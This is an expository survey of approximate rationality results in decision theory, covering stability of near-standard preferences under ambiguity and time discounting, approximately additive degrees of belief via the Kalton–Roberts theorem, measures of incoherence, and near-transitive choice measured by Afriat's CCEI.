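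The doubling sequence converges, because u(2ⁿx)/2ⁿ equals u(x) at every step. But the limit isn't additive, since the error between the two bets doesn't shrink when we divide by 2ⁿ. A better proof wouldn't fix this, because any linear v whose probabilities sum to 1 values at least one of the two $100 bets at $50 or more, while the person values both at $40. The gap is at least $10 and grows in proportion to the stakes.

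The exact result is correct but less impressive than it first appears. An experimenter can use it to rule out any bounded approximation for a homothetic person after a single violation. However, it doesn't show that such people can violate independence and still maximise subjective expected utility. The hypothesis excludes everyone who violates independence, including a person whose priors range only from 49.9% to 50.1%, whom most economists would call nearly standard.

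Limiting the stakes is a natural way to include such people. For acts that pay between $0 and $100, the person with priors from 40% to 60% always gives a value within $10 of the value given by someone who considers the states equally likely. With the narrower range, the gap is at most 10 cents. These acts form a cube with one dimension for each state, so the result for cubes that Cabello Sánchez and colleagues describe applies. It limits the gap to a fixed multiple of the largest violation, whatever the number of states. The approximating function may need a constant term, so we cannot always read it as a set of probabilities.

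### Ambiguity aversion that fades as stakes rise

In Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji's smooth ambiguity model, the answer depends on how the person reacts to large payments. The person attaches a weight to each prior, calculates an act's expected payment under each one, applies a function f to each expected payment, and takes the weighted average of the results. If f is a straight line, this is subjective expected utility. The person is ambiguity averse if f is concave and ambiguity loving if it is convex.

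Chambers and Echenique give one example of each. The function f(z) = z − e^(−z) is concave and f(z) = √(1 + z²) is convex, but both become nearly straight as z grows, and neither differs from z by more than 1. Averaging can't increase this difference, so in both cases u is within 1 of the act's expected payment under the average prior (their Corollary 7). Here u is the model's own index, not the sure equivalent, so an act that pays nothing has u = −1 in the first example and u = 1 in the second. The limit of 1 still holds if we convert u to sure amounts.

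Suppose a person with these preferences considers two priors equally credible, one giving the first state a probability of 25% and the other 75%. An act that pays $4 in that state has an expected payment of $1 under the first prior and $3 under the second. With the concave f, its sure equivalent is $1.94, six cents below the average of $2. If the act pays $100 instead, the sure equivalent is less than a billionth of a cent below the average of $50.

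The limit of 1 is one unit of the currency in which the payments are made. Using f(z) = z − Me^(−z/M) raises the limit to M, so with M = 1,000 the same reasoning covers a person whose ambiguity aversion never costs more than $1,000. The approximation exists because there is some fixed limit. Chambers and Echenique say that behaviour at high stakes determines whether the approximation exists, but they don't mean that we should expect people to become neutral towards ambiguity at high stakes.

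The available experiments don't favour an upper limit on the dollar cost of ambiguity. *Ellsberg Re-revisited*, an experiment with students and policy makers, found evidence of decreasing absolute ambiguity aversion, meaning that people mind ambiguity less when they are better off overall, and constant relative ambiguity aversion, meaning that their attitude stays the same when all payments grow in proportion. For someone neutral towards known risks, the cost of ambiguity would then grow in proportion too, as in the maxmin model. Baillon and Placido (2019) also concluded from their tests that models should allow for decreasing absolute aversion. But absolute aversion can decrease with or without an upper limit on the cost, so their result doesn't show whether there is one, and no laboratory can offer the unlimited stakes needed to find out.

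### Approximate scaling and approximate hedging

Chambers and Echenique also relax homotheticity itself. In their Theorem 5, a person may need some compensation, in dollars, for a ranking to survive a change of scale. If a suitably weighted sum of these compensations is at most Θ, some function v scales exactly and stays within 2Θ of u. They note that if the compensation is at most a constant M for every act and every change of scale, they can find a v as close to u as they like.

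In that case, u must scale exactly. For every act x and every λ, u(λx) and λu(x) differ by at most M. Applying this bound to μx with factor λ, and to x with factor λμ, puts both λu(μx) and λμu(x) within M of u(λμx), so they differ by at most 2M. Dividing by λ and letting λ grow gives u(μx) = μu(x). As in Theorem 3, a fixed allowance in dollars becomes negligible once the payments are large enough, so a preference that scales only approximately needs an allowance that grows with λ.

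Theorem 6 concerns uncertainty aversion, here meaning a preference for hedging. The exact axiom requires that if a person finds two acts at least as good as a sure amount c, they also find any mixture of the two at least as good as c. The relaxed axiom requires only that the mixture be at least as good as c − ε. Chambers and Echenique prove that u is then within dε of some utility function that satisfies the exact axiom, where d is the number of states.

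The value v(x) is the highest c for which x is a mixture of acts at least as good as c. A geometric theorem ensures that d such acts are enough when there are d states, and the proof adds them to the mixture one at a time, losing up to ε at each step. As with lotteries, combining the acts in pairs gives a tighter bound. The error is at most 2ε instead of 4ε for 4 states, and 4ε instead of 16ε for 16 states. Unlike the linear approximation, this one works at all stakes. Maxmin preferences satisfy the axiom exactly, with ε = 0.

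### Rewards at different dates

The doubling argument also applies to time. In Chambers and Echenique's model, a person values a reward of X dollars at date t at X·d(t). The discount factor d(t) is the value today of a dollar at date t, so d(0) = 1. The standard theory is exponential discounting, where d(t) = γᵗ, and it follows from an axiom called stationarity. Stationarity requires that a person who is indifferent between two dated rewards remain indifferent when both are moved earlier or later by the same amount of time.

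The relaxed axiom, δ-stationarity, records how far this fails. Suppose someone is indifferent between $100 in one year and $105 in two years, but wants $150 in one year to give up $100 today. Moving the first pair a year earlier requires multiplying the later payment by 150/105, or about 1.43. For a starting date t and a delay s, we can write this ratio as

r(s, t) = d(s + t) / (d(s)d(t)).

Stationarity holds if r is always 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and log r becomes the error in Hyers's inequality for the function log d. Theorem 8 then gives the following result. If

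½|log r(s, t)| + ¼|log r(2s, 2t)| + ⅛|log r(4s, 4t)| + … ≤ Θ

for all dates s and t, some exponential γᵗ satisfies |log(d(t)/γᵗ)| ≤ Θ at every date. A log gap of 0.1 means that the two discount factors differ by about 10%.

Corollary 9 shows that, for a fixed tolerance ε, the log gap is at most ε if r always lies between 1/(1 + ε) and 1 + ε. The weights ½, ¼, ⅛, … add up to 1, so the argument gives the slightly better bound log(1 + ε). Using logarithms also avoids a problem with the plain difference between d(t) and γᵗ, which is always small at distant dates because both numbers are close to zero.

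### Present bias and hyperbolic discounting

Economists often model impatience for immediate rewards with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount factor is 1 today and βγᵗ at every later date t, with β below 1. If s and t are both at least 1, r has two factors of β in its denominator and one in its numerator, so r = 1/β. With β = 0.7 this is 1.43, as in the example above. The log of the discount factor then differs from log γᵗ by |log 0.7|, or about 0.36, at every date from 1 on. This difference equals the bound log(1 + ε), so the bound can't be improved.

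Because the gap is the same at all later dates, γᵗ ranks any two delayed rewards exactly as the person does. It goes wrong only when one of the rewards is immediate. With γ at 0.95 per year, the person takes $100 today over $120 in a year, which is worth only $80 to them, but prefers $120 in six years to $100 in five. Exponential discounting with the same γ predicts that they wait both times, so it misses the reversal that the quasi-hyperbolic model was meant to explain. Still, someone who used it to choose for this person would secure at least 70% of the best available present value.

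Hyperbolic discounting, with d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), behaves differently. The ratio is

r(s, t) = 1 + k²st / (1 + k(s + t)),

which grows without limit when both s and t do. For any one date t, the errors in the doubling argument still have a finite sum, but the sum is log(1 + kt), which has no upper limit over all dates. The limiting exponential has γ = 1, which means no discounting at all. A smaller γ doesn't help, because γᵗ then eventually falls far below 1/(1 + kt). Chambers and Echenique's statement of Theorem 8 asks only for a convergent series, but this example shows that the theorem needs one error bound valid for all dates.

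Over a limited period, an exponential can come quite close to hyperbolic discounting. If k is 0.25 per year, $100 in four years is worth $50 today, and an exponential with γ = 0.87 keeps the log gap below 0.15 for ten years. Over a hundred years, the best choice of γ leaves a gap of about 0.95, so at some dates one discount factor is 2.6 times the other. An experiment with delays of a few months or years can therefore support a local approximation, but it can't show whether a global one exists. In the first ten years r reaches 1.45, about the same as in the quasi-hyperbolic example, but the gap is less than half as large, because the largest violation limits the gap without determining its size.

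### A tolerance measured in time

Theorem 11 uses continuous time and expresses ε as a length of delay. Chambers and Echenique assume that there is a largest possible payment, say $1,000, and measure the value of other payments by the delay that makes this one equally attractive. Suppose a person is indifferent between $500 today and $1,000 in four years. Under exact stationarity, they must also be indifferent between $500 in three years and $1,000 in seven. The relaxed axiom allows the latter delay to differ from seven years by up to ε.

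Under another axiom, each further year of delay lowers the logarithm of a reward's present value by at most λ. Theorem 11 then gives a log gap of at most λε between the approximation and the person's actual present value. With λ = 0.5 and an ε of one week, the gap is just under 0.01, or about 1% of the actual present value. The proof applies each of the two axioms once, without doubling, and errors do not accumulate over distant dates.

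To calculate the approximating utility of a delayed payment, first find the delay that makes $1,000 as good as receiving the payment now, and add the waiting time. The utility is the immediate payment that is as good as $1,000 after the total delay. This is exponential discounting only if the first delay is a linear function of the payment's logarithm. The theorem therefore guarantees approximate consistency over time, but a researcher has to check separately whether one constant discount rate fits all payments. Neither earlier discount function qualifies. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting drops suddenly just after today, which the limit on harm from waiting excludes. With hyperbolic discounting, the required adjustment to the delay has no upper limit.

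### Superstability

Theorem 10 returns to whole-number dates and yields exact exponential discounting from a relaxed axiom. It assumes that the discount factor strictly decreases and approaches zero. The axiom takes the proportional error r(s, t) − 1 as a sum of money today and asks which sum at date s + t the person finds equally good. The size of that later sum must not exceed Θ. In terms of the discount factor, this means

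|r(s, t) − 1| ≤ Θ·d(s + t).

With f = 1/d, the same condition is |f(s + t) − f(s)f(t)| ≤ Θ. *The stability of the equation f(x+y)=f(x)f(y)* (Baker, Lawrence and Zorzitto, 1979) proved that a function satisfying such an inequality is either bounded or exactly exponential. Mathematicians call this superstability, meaning that every unbounded approximate solution is exact. Since d approaches zero, f is unbounded, so both f and d must be exponential.

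A short calculation shows why. Take a date z at which f(z) is very large. By applying the inequality three times, we can compare f(z)f(x + y) with f(z)f(x)f(y), passing through f(z + x + y) and f(z + x)f(y). The two products differ by at most Θ(2 + |f(y)|). Dividing by f(z) gives

|f(x + y) − f(x)f(y)| ≤ Θ(2 + |f(y)|) / |f(z)|.

The left side doesn't depend on z, and we can choose z to make the right side as small as we like, so the left side must be zero.

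The axiom is demanding because the permitted error in r has to shrink as fast as the discount factor. In the quasi-hyperbolic example with β = 0.7 and γ = 0.95, the proportional error is always 0.43, but the equivalent later sum grows from about 1 when s + t is 10 years to about 103 when it is 100 years, so no Θ is large enough. A person whose discount factor is exponential except for a 1% error at date 1 also fails the axiom, because that error affects r(1, t) at every later t.

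Ger and Semrl (1996), in *The stability of the exponential equation*, report Ger's finding that superstability disappears when the problem is stated more naturally, by limiting the proportional error instead of the absolute one. Approximately exponential functions then need only be close to exponential ones, and Ger and Semrl prove that the largest possible distance tends to zero with the error. Corollary 9 measures violations proportionally, so it can include a person with a small, lasting present bias and show how far they are from exponential discounting. Theorem 10 excludes that person however large Θ is.

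## Degrees of belief that almost add up

The theorem on unknown probabilities derives a person's subjective probabilities from their choices between larger and larger payments. We can also ask the person directly how likely various events are. The doubling argument then fails, because no probability can exceed 1. The axiom to relax is additivity, the requirement that if two events exclude each other, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities.

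### Why probabilities should add

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defended additivity with a betting argument. He treated a person's probability for an event as the price at which they would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. Suppose an election has several candidates, and someone gives Alice a 30% chance of winning, Bob 40%, and "Alice or Bob" 60%. A bettor sells this person a ticket on Alice for 30 cents and one on Bob for 40 cents, and buys from them a ticket on "Alice or Bob" for 60 cents. If Alice or Bob wins, the person collects $1 on one ticket and pays $1 on another, and if anyone else wins, no ticket pays, so they lose 10 cents whatever happens. If they had priced "Alice or Bob" at 80 cents, the bettor would have made the opposite trades.

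By de Finetti's theorem, as stated in *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), a person's prices for any finite list of events avoid a sure loss if and only if they agree with some probability measure, which is a non-negative, additive assignment of probabilities that gives the certain event 1. If the prices come from such a measure, every bet has an expected payoff of zero under it, so no combination of bets can lose in every state. For the converse, the prices form a point with one coordinate for each event, and the points that come from probability measures form a convex set. If the person's point lies outside that set, a plane separates the two, and its coefficients give the stakes on each event that guarantee the person a loss.

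The argument assumes that the person values money linearly and will accept several bets at once. Both assumptions are more plausible when the stakes are small.

### The elementary bound

Gnacik, Guzik and Kania (2020), in *Approximate Modularity*, call a function f on events Δ-additive if it gives the impossible event 0 and

|f(A) + f(B) − f(A ∪ B)| ≤ Δ

whenever A and B exclude each other. Here A ∪ B is the event that A or B happens. In betting terms, no three-ticket trade like the one on Alice and Bob can guarantee a loss of more than Δ dollars.

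The obvious way to find a nearby additive function is to add up the person's probabilities for single states. An event with three states takes two additions, so the sum is within 2Δ of f. With n states, the gap is at most (n − 1)Δ. Splitting events in half helped with lotteries because the probability weights shrank the later errors, but it doesn't help here because there are no such weights.

This bound can be much too pessimistic. Suppose a draw has 101 tickets, and someone gives each single ticket no chance of winning and any k tickets together a chance of (k − 1)/100. For any two exclusive, non-empty events, the two chances add up to exactly 0.01 less than the chance the person gives to the combined event. Adding up the single tickets gives a total of 0, although the person is certain that some ticket will win. The gap is 1, the largest possible, because the person rounded every single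 ticket's chance down. If we instead start by giving each ticket the correct chance of 1/101, the resulting probabilities never differ from the person's degrees of belief by more than 0.01.

### One constant for any number of states

Nigel Kalton and James Roberts proved in 1983 that a good choice always exists. Their theorem gives a constant K such that every Δ-additive function f has an additive function μ with

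|f(A) − μ(A)| ≤ KΔ for every event A.

The same K works for any number of states, including infinitely many. Lotteries differ because they form a simplex, whereas each event is a corner of a cube, with coordinate 1 for each state it contains and 0 for the others. A single constant works for cubes of every dimension, but not for simplexes.

The proof is easiest to follow in *Approximate Modularity Revisited* (Feige, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2016), which subtracts from f the closest function of the standard form. This leaves a remainder g, whose largest absolute value is M. Since g violates additivity by no more than f does, it is enough to show that M is at most a constant times Δ.

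Since no further correction can lower M, we can weight the events where g equals M and those where it equals −M so that every state appears equally often in both groups. Otherwise we could shift a little weight between states and bring both extremes closer to zero. The complement of an event with value −M has a value close to M, so combining the first group with the complements of the second gives N events, with repeats allowed, whose average value is almost M. Each state belongs to exactly half of these events.

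Suppose we cut these events into pieces and join the pieces into fewer events, say two-thirds of N. No event can have a value above M, so the total falls from almost NM to at most ⅔NM, a drop of roughly ⅓NM or more. Each cut or join changes the total by at most Δ, so if every event needs only a few of them, M can't be large.

We can use an expander graph to cut the events into pieces. The graph links N points on the left to ⅔N points on the right with few lines, yet any half of the left points can be paired along the lines with different right points. We place one event at each left point. The events that contain a given state occupy half of these points, so we can pair those points with different right points and send the state along the chosen lines. No right point receives the same state twice, so the pieces that meet there are disjoint and can be joined.

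Kalton and Roberts used a graph of Nicholas Pippenger's with an average of six lines at each left point, so each event breaks into about six pieces, regardless of the number of states. This takes 5 cuts and 5⅓ joins per event, so if the average value were exactly M, M would be at most 31Δ. Choosing the collection weakened the bound in the original proof to 44.5Δ.

### How large the constant is

A better graph lowers K directly. Bondarenko, Prymak and Radchenko, in *On Concentrators and Related Approximation Constants*, found one with 5.05 lines per point, which brought K down to 38.8. Feige and colleagues then proved a bound of 24, but allowed the approximating function a constant term. An additive function must assign 0 to the impossible event, and removing the constant term can double the error, so their result did not replace 38.8. In 2026 Ho and Kania lowered K to 18.70835, partly by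 recombining intersections of the extreme events as well as the events themselves.

Gnacik and colleagues proved that K is at least 3. Dividing the values in their example by three turns them into degrees of belief. Sort the states into n groups of equal size. The person is certain of any event that contains one whole group and at least one state from each of the others, and gives every other possible event a probability of ⅓. Additivity never fails by more than ⅓, because the person is never certain of two exclusive events. An additive function has to divide its total among the groups, so when n is large, at least one group gets a value near 0. If the groups are also large, we can choose one state from each of the others that together add almost nothing. The event made up of that group and those states then has a value near 0, but the person is certain of it, so the gap approaches 1, or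 3Δ.

Degrees of belief between 0 and 1 are always within 1 of the function that assigns 0 to every event, so an upper bound of 1 or more on the distance is vacuous. The table shows what each value of K would imply.

| K | Guarantee for Δ = 0.01 | Δ at which the guarantee becomes vacuous |
|---|---|---|
| 44.5 (1983) | 0.445 | 2.2% |
| 38.8 | 0.388 | 2.6% |
| 18.70835 (2026) | 0.187 | 5.3% |
| 3 (lowest possible) | 0.030 | 33.3% |

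Even with the 2026 constant, an error of one percentage point in each sum allows a gap of almost 19 points. We can be sure that the person also considers A more likely than B only if μ favours A by more than twice that, or 37 points. The elementary bound is tighter for up to 19 states. But the answers to just ten unrelated yes-or-no questions distinguish 1,024 states, for which the elementary bound is 1,023 points.

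### Turning the result into probabilities

The additive function in the theorem may give some events negative values, and its total may differ from 1, so it need not be a probability measure. Duanmu, Liu and Schrittesser (2026), in *Loeb Equivalence for General Internal Probability Spaces*, had to correct both faults to solve a problem about probabilities with infinitely small errors.

The first step is to replace μ(A) with the largest value that μ takes on any part of A, which amounts to dropping the states with negative values. The person's own probabilities are never negative, so μ is never below −KΔ, and this step adds at most KΔ to the gap. The second step is to divide by the total. When the errors are infinitely small, the division adds nothing significant to the gap, but for ordinary errors we need a figure for how much it adds.

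If the total is above 1, dividing by it lowers every value, so no event can end up more than 2KΔ above f. The same bound holds for the event's complement. Since f gives an event and its complement values that sum to within Δ of 1, no event can end up more than (2K + 1)Δ below f. If the total is below 1, the same reasoning gives a smaller gap. So there is always a true probability measure within (2K + 1)Δ of the person's beliefs.

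With K = 18.70835, this bound is about 38.4Δ. The gap is therefore at most 0.384 when Δ = 0.01, and the guarantee becomes vacuous when Δ reaches 0.026. The elementary method needs only the division, after which the gap is still at most (n − 1)Δ, so its guarantee is tighter for up to 39 states.

### Incoherence as a rate of loss

Philosophers and statisticians call degrees of belief coherent if they agree with a probability measure. They have also asked how incoherent a given set of beliefs is. The size of the sure loss can't measure this by itself, because a bettor can double the loss by doubling the stakes. *Two Measures of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1998) therefore divides the loss by the amount that one side has to put up to cover its bets. *Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) adds a neutral version that divides by the face value of the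 tickets. When there are several bets, the divisor is either the sum of these amounts or the largest of them.

One of their examples is a person who will pay 60 cents for a $1 ticket on an event and 60 cents for a $1 ticket against it. The person pays $1.20 and collects $1, for a sure loss of 20 cents. Each of the six definitions gives a different rate for this example.

| Size of a single bet | Adding the sizes | Taking the largest |
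|---|---|---|
| Face value ($1) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Most the person can lose (60 cents) | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Most the bettor can lose (40 cents) | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Schervish and colleagues also apply the idea to the common practice of testing hypotheses at the 5% level however noisy the data are. In their example, a statistician takes one measurement to decide whether a quantity is 0 or 1. The 5% test is the best choice for someone who gives 0 a prior probability of 76% if the measurement's standard deviation is 1, or 67% if it is 2. By using the test in both cases, the statistician in effect buys a ticket at 76 cents and sells the same ticket at 67 cents. Dividing the sure loss by what the statistician has to put up gives a rate of 8.3%.

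The Kalton–Roberts theorem leads to a bound on the rate based on total face value. If some probability measure is within δ of all the person's prices, a bettor's expected profit under that measure is at most δ per dollar of face value, and a guaranteed profit can't be larger than an expected one. So if no three-ticket trade guarantees the person a loss of more than Δ, no combination of bets can guarantee them a loss of more than (2K + 1)Δ per dollar of face value.

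Duality in linear programming gives the converse, so the highest rate of sure loss equals the uniform distance to the nearest coherent prices. In the election example, the bettor gains 10 cents on $3 of tickets, a rate of 3⅓%, and moving each of the three prices by 3⅓ cents makes them coherent. Andrews proposes the measure for testing language models and notes that a computer can find this rate efficiently from a finite list of events and their possible outcomes. Δ, by contrast, has to cover every pair of exclusive events.

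### Why closer is better

Full coherence requires certainty about every logical truth, however complicated, so some philosophers have concluded that it can't be a standard for human beings. Lyle Zynda replied in 1996 that an ideal can guide people who never reach it. No machinist can turn a perfect cylinder on a lathe, but the specification still determines which parts are better and gives the machinist a reason to improve the lathe.

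The reply works only if getting closer to coherence has some benefit. According to Konek's *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Julia Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts* offers two. Anyone with incoherent beliefs can move them towards coherence in a way that is guaranteed to make them more accurate and also reduces the sure loss a bettor can impose.

Philosophers often measure inaccuracy with the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities and the truth, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. If someone gives both rain and no rain a probability of 0.6, their score is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whatever the weather. Lowering both probabilities to 0.55 reduces the score to 0.505, and lowering them to 0.5 reduces it to 0.5. The rate of sure loss per dollar of face value falls from 0.1 to 0.05 to 0. De Bona and Staffel proved in 2017 that moving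 straight towards the nearest coherent beliefs improves accuracy whatever turns out to be true, provided the distance matches the accuracy measure and the measure is convex.

A less incoherent person can still be less accurate than a more incoherent one. Someone who gives rain 0.9 and no rain 0.15 is closer to coherence than the person who gives each 0.6, but if it stays dry, their Brier score is 1.53 instead of 0.52, and lower scores are more accurate. Under the Brier score, the largest improvement a person could have secured in every possible outcome equals the squared distance from their beliefs to the nearest coherent ones, so the less incoherent person has less accuracy to gain for certain. That improvement is 0.02 for the person who gives each 0.6 and about 0.001 for the other. The theorem doesn't establish whether this makes the less incoherent person's beliefs better overall.

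Konek raises a similar difficulty about action. A sure loss shows that a person's beliefs guide action less well than they could, but he argues that the size of the loss doesn't measure how well they guide it. In a place where it rains one day in ten, someone who gives rain 0.15 and no rain 0.9 is open to a sure loss, and someone who gives rain 0.9 and no rain 0.1 isn't. The first will still make better decisions about when to carry an umbrella. Konek thinks Staffel's strategy needs only a small change to deal with this.

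### Which distance?

A more general objection is that the degree of incoherence depends on how we measure it, and different measures can rank the same two people in opposite orders. Suppose one person gives 0.6 to both answers to a single yes-or-no question, and another gives 0.55 to both answers to each of ten unrelated questions. The first person's rate of sure loss per dollar of total face value is 0.1 and the second's is 0.05, so the first looks worse. If we divide by the face value of the largest ticket instead, the rates are 0.2 and 1, and the second looks five times as bad. Staffel, who wants to measure a person's overall incoherence, objects to the first measure because it counts only the worst inconsistency. Zynda's own measure depends on how much of a person's belief is exactly coherent. The person with the 101 tickets would score badly on it, though all their probabilities are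 within 0.01 of correct ones.

Part of the reply is that the measures serve different purposes. Uniform distance limits the error in any single probability, so it is the right measure for predicting which of two events a person will bet on. The sum of the errors determines how much a bettor can win when the size of each ticket is limited. De Bona and Staffel also showed in 2018 that one way of approaching coherence both improves accuracy and reduces sure loss, so philosophers can advise people on how to improve before agreeing on one measure.

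The choice matters more for the size of a guarantee. On a list of m events, the sum of the errors is between one and m times the largest error. The two measures therefore reach zero together, but the factor m brings back the dependence on size that Kalton and Roberts removed. A thousand probabilities that are each off by 0.01 have a largest error, or uniform distance, of 0.01 and a total error of 10. Their theorem gives one constant for any number of states only because it measures the gap by the largest error.

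## Choices that are almost free of cycles

In the results on risk, ambiguity and time, people may violate independence or stationarity, but each still has a complete and transitive ranking, which is why there is a utility function u to compare with the standard function v. If someone prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, no utility function represents the preference, because u(x) would have to be larger than itself. An approximate theorem about transitivity therefore can't bound the distance between u and v, but it can show that the person comes close to maximising some utility function.

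### Differences too small to notice

The mildest failure of transitivity involves only indifference. The psychologist Duncan Luce gave an example in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956). Suppose someone prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. An experimenter prepares 401 cups, going from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. The person can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so they are indifferent between the first and the second, the second and the third, and so on. If indifference were transitive, they would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but they prefer the first.

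Luce's solution was to let the person prefer x to y only if the difference in utility exceeds a threshold ε:

u(x) > u(y) + ε.

If the utility of a cup is minus its number of cubes and ε is 0.3, the person notices a difference of 0.31 cubes but not one of 0.30. Strict preference is still transitive, because two noticeable differences in the same direction add up to a larger one.

A strict preference of this kind is called a semiorder. Besides the rule that nothing is better than itself, it satisfies two axioms:

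- If x is better than y and z is better than w, then x is better than w or z is better than y.
- If x is better than y and y is better than z, then every other option w is worse than x or better than z.

Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved in 1958 that, for finitely many options, the axioms are also sufficient for a utility function with a constant threshold to exist. Without the second axiom, the preference is an interval order, and the threshold may vary between options.

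If someone's preferences form a semiorder and they pick an option x to which they prefer no other available option, then u(x) ≥ u(y) − ε for every available y, which is the definition of ε-maximisation. Luce's axioms therefore justify the margin that economists have tended to distrust. We can use the threshold as the unit of utility and estimate its size from choices. In the coffee example, getting from the first cup to the last takes at least 14 steps between indifferent cups. If the last cup has utility 0 and the first has utility 1, ε must therefore be at least 1/14, and since 13 steps are not enough, it must be below 1/13.

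### Purchases that contradict each other

Cycles of strict preference are more serious, and economists look for them in records of what people buy. A consumer who buys a bundle of goods x when another bundle y would have cost no more reveals a preference for x over y. If y would have cost less, the revealed preference is strict, since she could have bought y plus a little more of everything.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids any cycle of revealed preferences that contains a strict preference. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing utility function rationalises it (as stated in Chen, Lanier and Quah, *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, 2024). A utility function rationalises the purchases if no bundle the consumer could have afforded has a higher utility than the one she bought.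 According to the survey *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024), similar conditions work for many other models of choice. They are often easy to derive from a model, and they often characterise it completely.

Federico Echenique illustrates a violation with two purchases in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021). A consumer buys 0.4 units of one good and 0.8 of another when their prices are ½ and 1. Later, when the prices are 1 and ½, she buys one unit of the first good and none of the second. The table shows what each bundle costs at each pair of prices.

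| Prices | Cost of (0.4, 0.8) | Cost of (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (½, 1), when she buys (0.4, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| (1, ½), when she buys (1, 0) | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Each time, the consumer buys one of the two bundles when the other is cheaper. This reveals a strict preference for each bundle over the other, so no increasing utility function rationalises both purchases.

### Shrinking the budgets

To relax GARP, Afriat proposed ignoring comparisons in which the other bundle is only slightly cheaper. For a fraction e between 0 and 1, buying x reveals a preference for x over y only if y would have cost at most e times what the consumer spent. The preference is strict if y would have cost less than that. With e = 0.95, for example, a comparison counts only if y was at least 5% cheaper than x. The relaxed axiom, e-GARP, forbids cycles of these preferences that contain a strict one.

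Polisson and Quah (2024) prove the corresponding theorem in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*. A list of purchases satisfies e-GARP if and only if there is a continuous, increasing utility function under which each bundle the consumer bought has at least as much utility as every bundle costing up to e times what she spent.

One direction has a short proof. Suppose such a U exists and there is a cycle. Utility can't rise at any step and returns to its starting value, so it stays constant around the cycle. But at a strict step, the other bundle y costs less than the limit, so a slightly larger bundle is also within the limit and has more utility than y. The bundle she bought has at least as much utility as this larger bundle, and therefore more than y, which contradicts constant utility.

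For the other direction, write pᵗ for the prices at purchase t and xᵗ for the bundle. If the purchases satisfy e-GARP, a theorem about inequalities supplies a number φᵗ and a positive number λᵗ for each purchase such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

φˢ ≤ φᵗ + λᵗ(cost of xˢ at prices pᵗ − e × cost of xᵗ at prices pᵗ).

Then define the utility of any bundle x as the smallest value, over all purchases t, of

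φᵗ + λᵗ(cost of x at prices pᵗ − e × cost of xᵗ at prices pᵗ).

The inequalities ensure that the utility of xᵗ is at least φᵗ. Any bundle that costs no more than e times what she spent at purchase t has a utility of at most φᵗ, because the last bracket is then zero or negative. For Echenique's two purchases and e = 0.75, this method can give

U(a, b) = the smaller of ½a + b − 0.5 and 5a + 2.5b − 3.75,

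where a and b are the amounts of the two goods. The first bundle has utility 0.25, and nothing costing up to 0.75 at the first prices has more. The second has utility 0, and nothing costing up to 0.75 at the second prices has more.

The same e appears in the axiom and in the representation, so the error doesn't grow in either direction, whereas in the theorem on lotteries it grew with the number of prizes and the converse added another constant. The match is exact here partly because the conclusion is weaker. The theorem shows that a consumer's purchases are nearly the best available under some standard utility function, but not that her preference is close to a standard one. The tolerance is a share of spending, so utility needs no normalisation, but the theorem doesn't limit how much utility she loses, which could be a great deal even if the share is only the last 5% of her budget.

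The critical cost-efficiency index, or CCEI, is the upper limit of the values of e at which a consumer's purchases contain no cycle. In the example, the first purchase reveals a preference for the first bundle over the second when e is at least 0.5, and the second purchase reveals the opposite preference when e is at least 0.8. The cycle disappears when e is below 0.8, so the CCEI is 0.8. A computer can find the index by repeatedly trying a value of e, checking for cycles, and halving the range that could contain the index. Additional purchases can lower a consumer's CCEI but never raise it, since they can only add comparisons. A low enough e makes the theorem vacuous. Below 0.5, neither purchase reveals a preference between the two bundles, so any purchases with these relative costs would pass.

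A suitable utility function exists for every e below 0.8 but not for 0.8 itself, because at 0.8 the cycle remains and one of its steps is strict. So none of these functions fits best. Chen, Lanier and Quah show that this problem is common, and propose a way to judge what is good for the consumer without a best-fitting function. They call one bundle robustly preferred to another if there is some utility function such that every function that fits at least as well ranks the first bundle at least as high as the second. In the example, every function that fits with an e of 0.75 or more ranks (0.4, 0.8) at least as high as (1, 0), because her first purchase cost so much more than the bundle she passed up. We can therefore conclude that (0.4, 0.8) is at least as good for her, even though her choices contradict each other.

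### What a score of 0.8 means

Economists often take a CCEI of 0.8 to mean that the consumer wasted 20% of her income. Echenique objects that other calculations of waste are just as plausible and give different answers. For example, if the consumer had bought each bundle at the other's prices, she would have paid 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 instead of 2 for the same goods, a saving of 35%.

His second objection is that the CCEI can fail to reflect how stable a consumer's preferences are. In his example, Alice departs from her usual preference once in ten periods, while Bob alternates between two preferences. Both have a CCEI of 0.8, although Alice is much more consistent.

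We can construct such a pair from the two purchases above. Let the prices be (½, 1) in odd periods and (1, ½) in even ones, and let each person spend 1 per period. Alice normally wants only the first good, so she buys (1, 0) in even periods and (2, 0) in every odd period but one, when she buys (0.4, 0.8). Bob buys (1, 0) in every even period and (0.4, 0.8) in every odd one. Alice's one unusual purchase conflicts with her even-period purchases exactly as Bob's odd-period purchases conflict with his. The CCEI depends only on the cycle that is hardest to break, so it is the same for both of them, even though Alice made one mistake and Bob made five.

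Polisson and Quah reply to the first objection by restating the theorem in terms of cost. Instead of asking whether the consumer could have got more utility for her money, they ask whether she could have got the same utility for less. They prove that, under mild conditions, the two questions lead to the same e. A CCEI of 0.8 then has two implications:

- For any figure slightly above 20%, there is a utility function under which she could not have saved more than that share on any single purchase while reaching the same utility.
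- Under every continuous, increasing utility function, there is at least one purchase on which she could have saved 20%, or as close to it as we like.

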